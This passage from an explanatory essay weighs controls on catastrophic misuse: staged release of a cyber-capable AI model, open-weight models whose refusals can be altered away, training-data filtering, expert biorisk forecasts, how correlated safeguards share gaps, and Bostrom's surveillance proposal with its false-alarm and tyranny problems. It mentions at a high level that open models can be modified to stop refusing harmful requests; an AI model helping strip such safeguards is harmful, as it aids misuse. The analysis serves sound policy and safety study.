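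OpenAI used these methods together when it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that a limited set of organizations would get the model from 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to give more users a version with looser cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

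Releasing a hacking tool in stages is meant to let defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. This works well for software, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, but less well for biology. A few months' warning about a new way to make a pathogen would help much less if the vaccine took a year.

### The limit set by open-weight models

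None of these methods works reliably once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The developer can't monitor it or verify its users, and other people can alter it, so it may stop refusing harmful requests. The developer also can't recall the model if someone later discovers that it has a dangerous ability.

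Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If a closed model became able to guide a novice through a dangerous project in January, an open one might be able to by May, and restrictions on the closed model would then have delayed access by four months. The estimate concerns general ability, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

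Even a short delay gives testers time to learn what the closed model can do and to warn developers who are about to publish a similar one. Many people who would misuse a chatbot on impulse would not set up a large model themselves. But a four-month wait would do little to hinder anyone who plans for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

Developers of open models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes models trained on data with text about dangerous biology removed. The models performed normally on other subjects but much worse on this one, even after fairly extensive attempts to teach them the missing material. They were small by current standards, however, and filtering does not prevent a model from using information it is given later.

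A government could ban developers from publishing the most capable models, but universities and small companies rely on open models, and outside researchers can examine them much more thoroughly than closed ones. A ban in one country would also have limited effect while developers elsewhere kept publishing.

### A forecast of what the controls could achieve

Nobody can measure how much these controls would reduce the risk of an epidemic that has not happened, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with excellent forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The panel then revised the estimate under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

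| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with DNA screening and AI safeguards | 0.4% |

By the experts' estimates, the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk from AI that could help half of all non-experts. A yearly risk of 1.25 per cent adds up to about 12 per cent over ten years, and one of 0.4 per cent adds up to about 4 per cent.

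The 0.4 per cent estimate assumes stronger safeguards than exist today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that all major economies would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and that the leading AI models would have to be closed and protected against misuse. The United States requires screening only for federally funded buyers, and open models are a few months behind the leading ones.

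The experts' other answers should also be treated with caution. Most of the panel expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but a test by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' own conditional forecasts implied that they should then raise their estimate of the risk about fivefold. But the 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed after that test again gave a median of 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because they were not the same group and were mostly answering a slightly different question, but it suggests that forecasters do not always react to news as they say they will.

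A quarter of those 77 people put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. After 65 of them learned that AI had not clearly helped novices in the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which customer screening would do little to prevent.

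### What a 99 per cent effective control achieves

The experts' forecasts concern an epidemic that would be terrible but far from the end of civilization. With an ideal doomsday button, one failure is enough, so a control has to stop nearly every attempt. Suppose that the people with access would be expected to use the button five times over some period:

| Share of attempts that the control stops | Expected uses that remain | Risk of at least one use |
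|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

A control that stops 99 per cent of attempts cuts the risk from near certainty to about one in twenty.

But the 5 per cent figure assumes that each attempt has a separate 1 per cent chance of getting through. Suppose instead that 99 out of 100 suppliers check their customers perfectly and one never checks at all. The risk is still 5 per cent if attackers choose suppliers at random, but it returns to 99.3 per cent if they all learn which supplier is careless, because the control then stops nobody.

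Layers of protection can also share gaps. Two controls that each stop 90 per cent of attempts will together stop 99 per cent if the second catches 90 per cent of what the first misses. If both miss the same attempts, the second adds nothing, and the risk is 39 per cent instead of 5. This could happen if many suppliers used the same screening software, or if an AI company's classifier had been trained on the same examples as the model it was protecting. A national standard like the one NIST is writing improves the worst suppliers, but any mistake in it will affect every supplier.

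Often nobody knows whether such a gap exists. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the control works as well as the tests suggest, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw every attacker can use. The overall risk is then about 14 per cent, more than two-thirds of it from the possible flaw. Making the control 99.9 rather than 99 per cent effective would lower the risk to about 10 per cent. Halving the chance of a hidden flaw would lower it slightly more, so hiring people to look for flaws may be a better use of money than improving a control that already passes its tests.

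### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Bostrom supports several narrow controls, including background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everybody else. He would also slow down research that makes dangerous things easier, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speed up protective research. But he does not think such measures can protect civilization against every possible discovery. Neither secrecy nor a ban on materials works in his hypothetical history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, and some attackers will not care whether they get caught.

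He argues that the only general protection against individuals is a state that can watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a pendant with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, an official reviews it and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate images, and other people and machines watch the officials for abuse.

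Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. For today's population, that would be roughly $1.15 trillion a year. Every country would need a similar system, since an attacker could otherwise work in a country without one.

He does not recommend building it now, and he says he leaves out most of the objections, partly because people already know them. He argues that if much more surveillance were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, even people who distrust it would presumably want it. In some of his scenarios, though, the system would have to be running before anyone made the discovery, so people would have to accept it without knowing whether they would ever need it.

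### The false-alarm problem

Surveillance must also pick out very rare people from a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose that a million people have access to a doomsday button and exactly one is planning to use it. A test is 99 per cent accurate both ways: it flags 99 per cent of attackers and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. Among the 999,999 innocent people, it wrongly flags 1 per cent:

0.01 × 999,999 ≈ 10,000

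The test will probably flag the attacker as well, but each person it flags has about a 1 in 10,100 chance of being the attacker. If investigators spent 20 hours on each case, they would need 200,000 hours, or more than 100 people working for a year, to find the attacker. Locking up everyone the test flagged would imprison about 10,000 innocent people.

A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would reduce the 10,000 to about 100, and a third would leave about one. The three together would still have a 97 per cent chance of catching the attacker. Real tests are unlikely to be independent, however, because a lonely person with an unusual but innocent hobby may look suspicious to all three.

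Screening produces far fewer false alarms when few people have access. In a laboratory with 1,000 staff, the same test would wrongly flag about ten, and managers could talk to each of them. This is a good reason to screen people who handle the most dangerous materials before trying to screen the public.

Bostrom's imaginary system would partly solve this problem, because it looks for preparations, which may be far more distinctive than a dangerous personality, and because most alarms would lead to a question instead of an arrest. If it wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, there would be about 2.2 million false alarms a day worldwide, which 45,000 officials could handle if each took 50 a day. If it wrongly flagged each person once a month, it would need more than five million officials. In either case, officials who almost never saw a real attacker might stop paying attention.

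The system would also have to stop almost every attacker. If one person in a million is undeterrable, which is Bostrom's figure, more than 8,000 people might each try to destroy a city. Stopping 99 per cent of them would still leave about 80 cities destroyed.

### Abuse and the danger of permanent tyranny

Past mass surveillance has been much less effective than Bostrom's version would need to be. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The finding shows that a government can run a vast surveillance programme for years with little benefit. It doesn't show that Bostrom's system would fail, because telephone records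 reveal far less than a camera around everyone's neck would.

The people who run such a system can misuse it. In 2013 the agency's inspector general told the Senate about 12 confirmed cases in the previous ten years in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance, some of them to spy on partners or former partners. Governments have done much worse. Leaked Chinese documents show that in one week of June 2017 a computerized policing system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706. In Bostrom's terms, most of these people would be false alarms, but the officials were pursuing a policy of repression and did not treat the detentions as mistakes.

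Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry warn in *Existential security* (2023) that governments can use talk of humanity's survival to justify extraordinary powers. People outside a secret programme cannot easily check whether the danger is real, and the public would see the same evidence whether the government had prevented an attack or invented the threat. Ćirković also worries that repression creates new enemies, which would add to the danger.

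In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan described the worst outcome, a lasting totalitarian world government. Totalitarian governments have usually softened or fallen after a leader died, or when their people could see that others lived better in freer countries. A world government would leave no freer countries to compare with, and better surveillance could help it crush dissent before anyone organized. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of such a government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. A permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe of the same order as the ones that surveillance is supposed to prevent.

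Whether total surveillance is worth the risk of tyranny depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose surveillance would prevent 99 per cent of attacks but bring a 0.1 per cent chance each year of permanent tyranny. In Sotos's example, where attackers create a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, surveillance would replace that risk with another of about the same size. If nuclear weapons were very easy to make, and attacks would otherwise destroy civilization within a few years, surveillance would reduce the overall risk enormously.

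Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, including which inventions depend on which others, so that governments can steer away from the dangerous ones instead of monitoring everyone after they have been invented. He accepts that critics will find this too complex, but replies that people have often called technical problems impossible shortly before someone solved them. A partial map of one field, such as virology, seems more achievable than a map of everything. But any map good enough to show a government which technologies are dangerous would also show an attacker which ones to pursue, so only a few people could safely have access to it.
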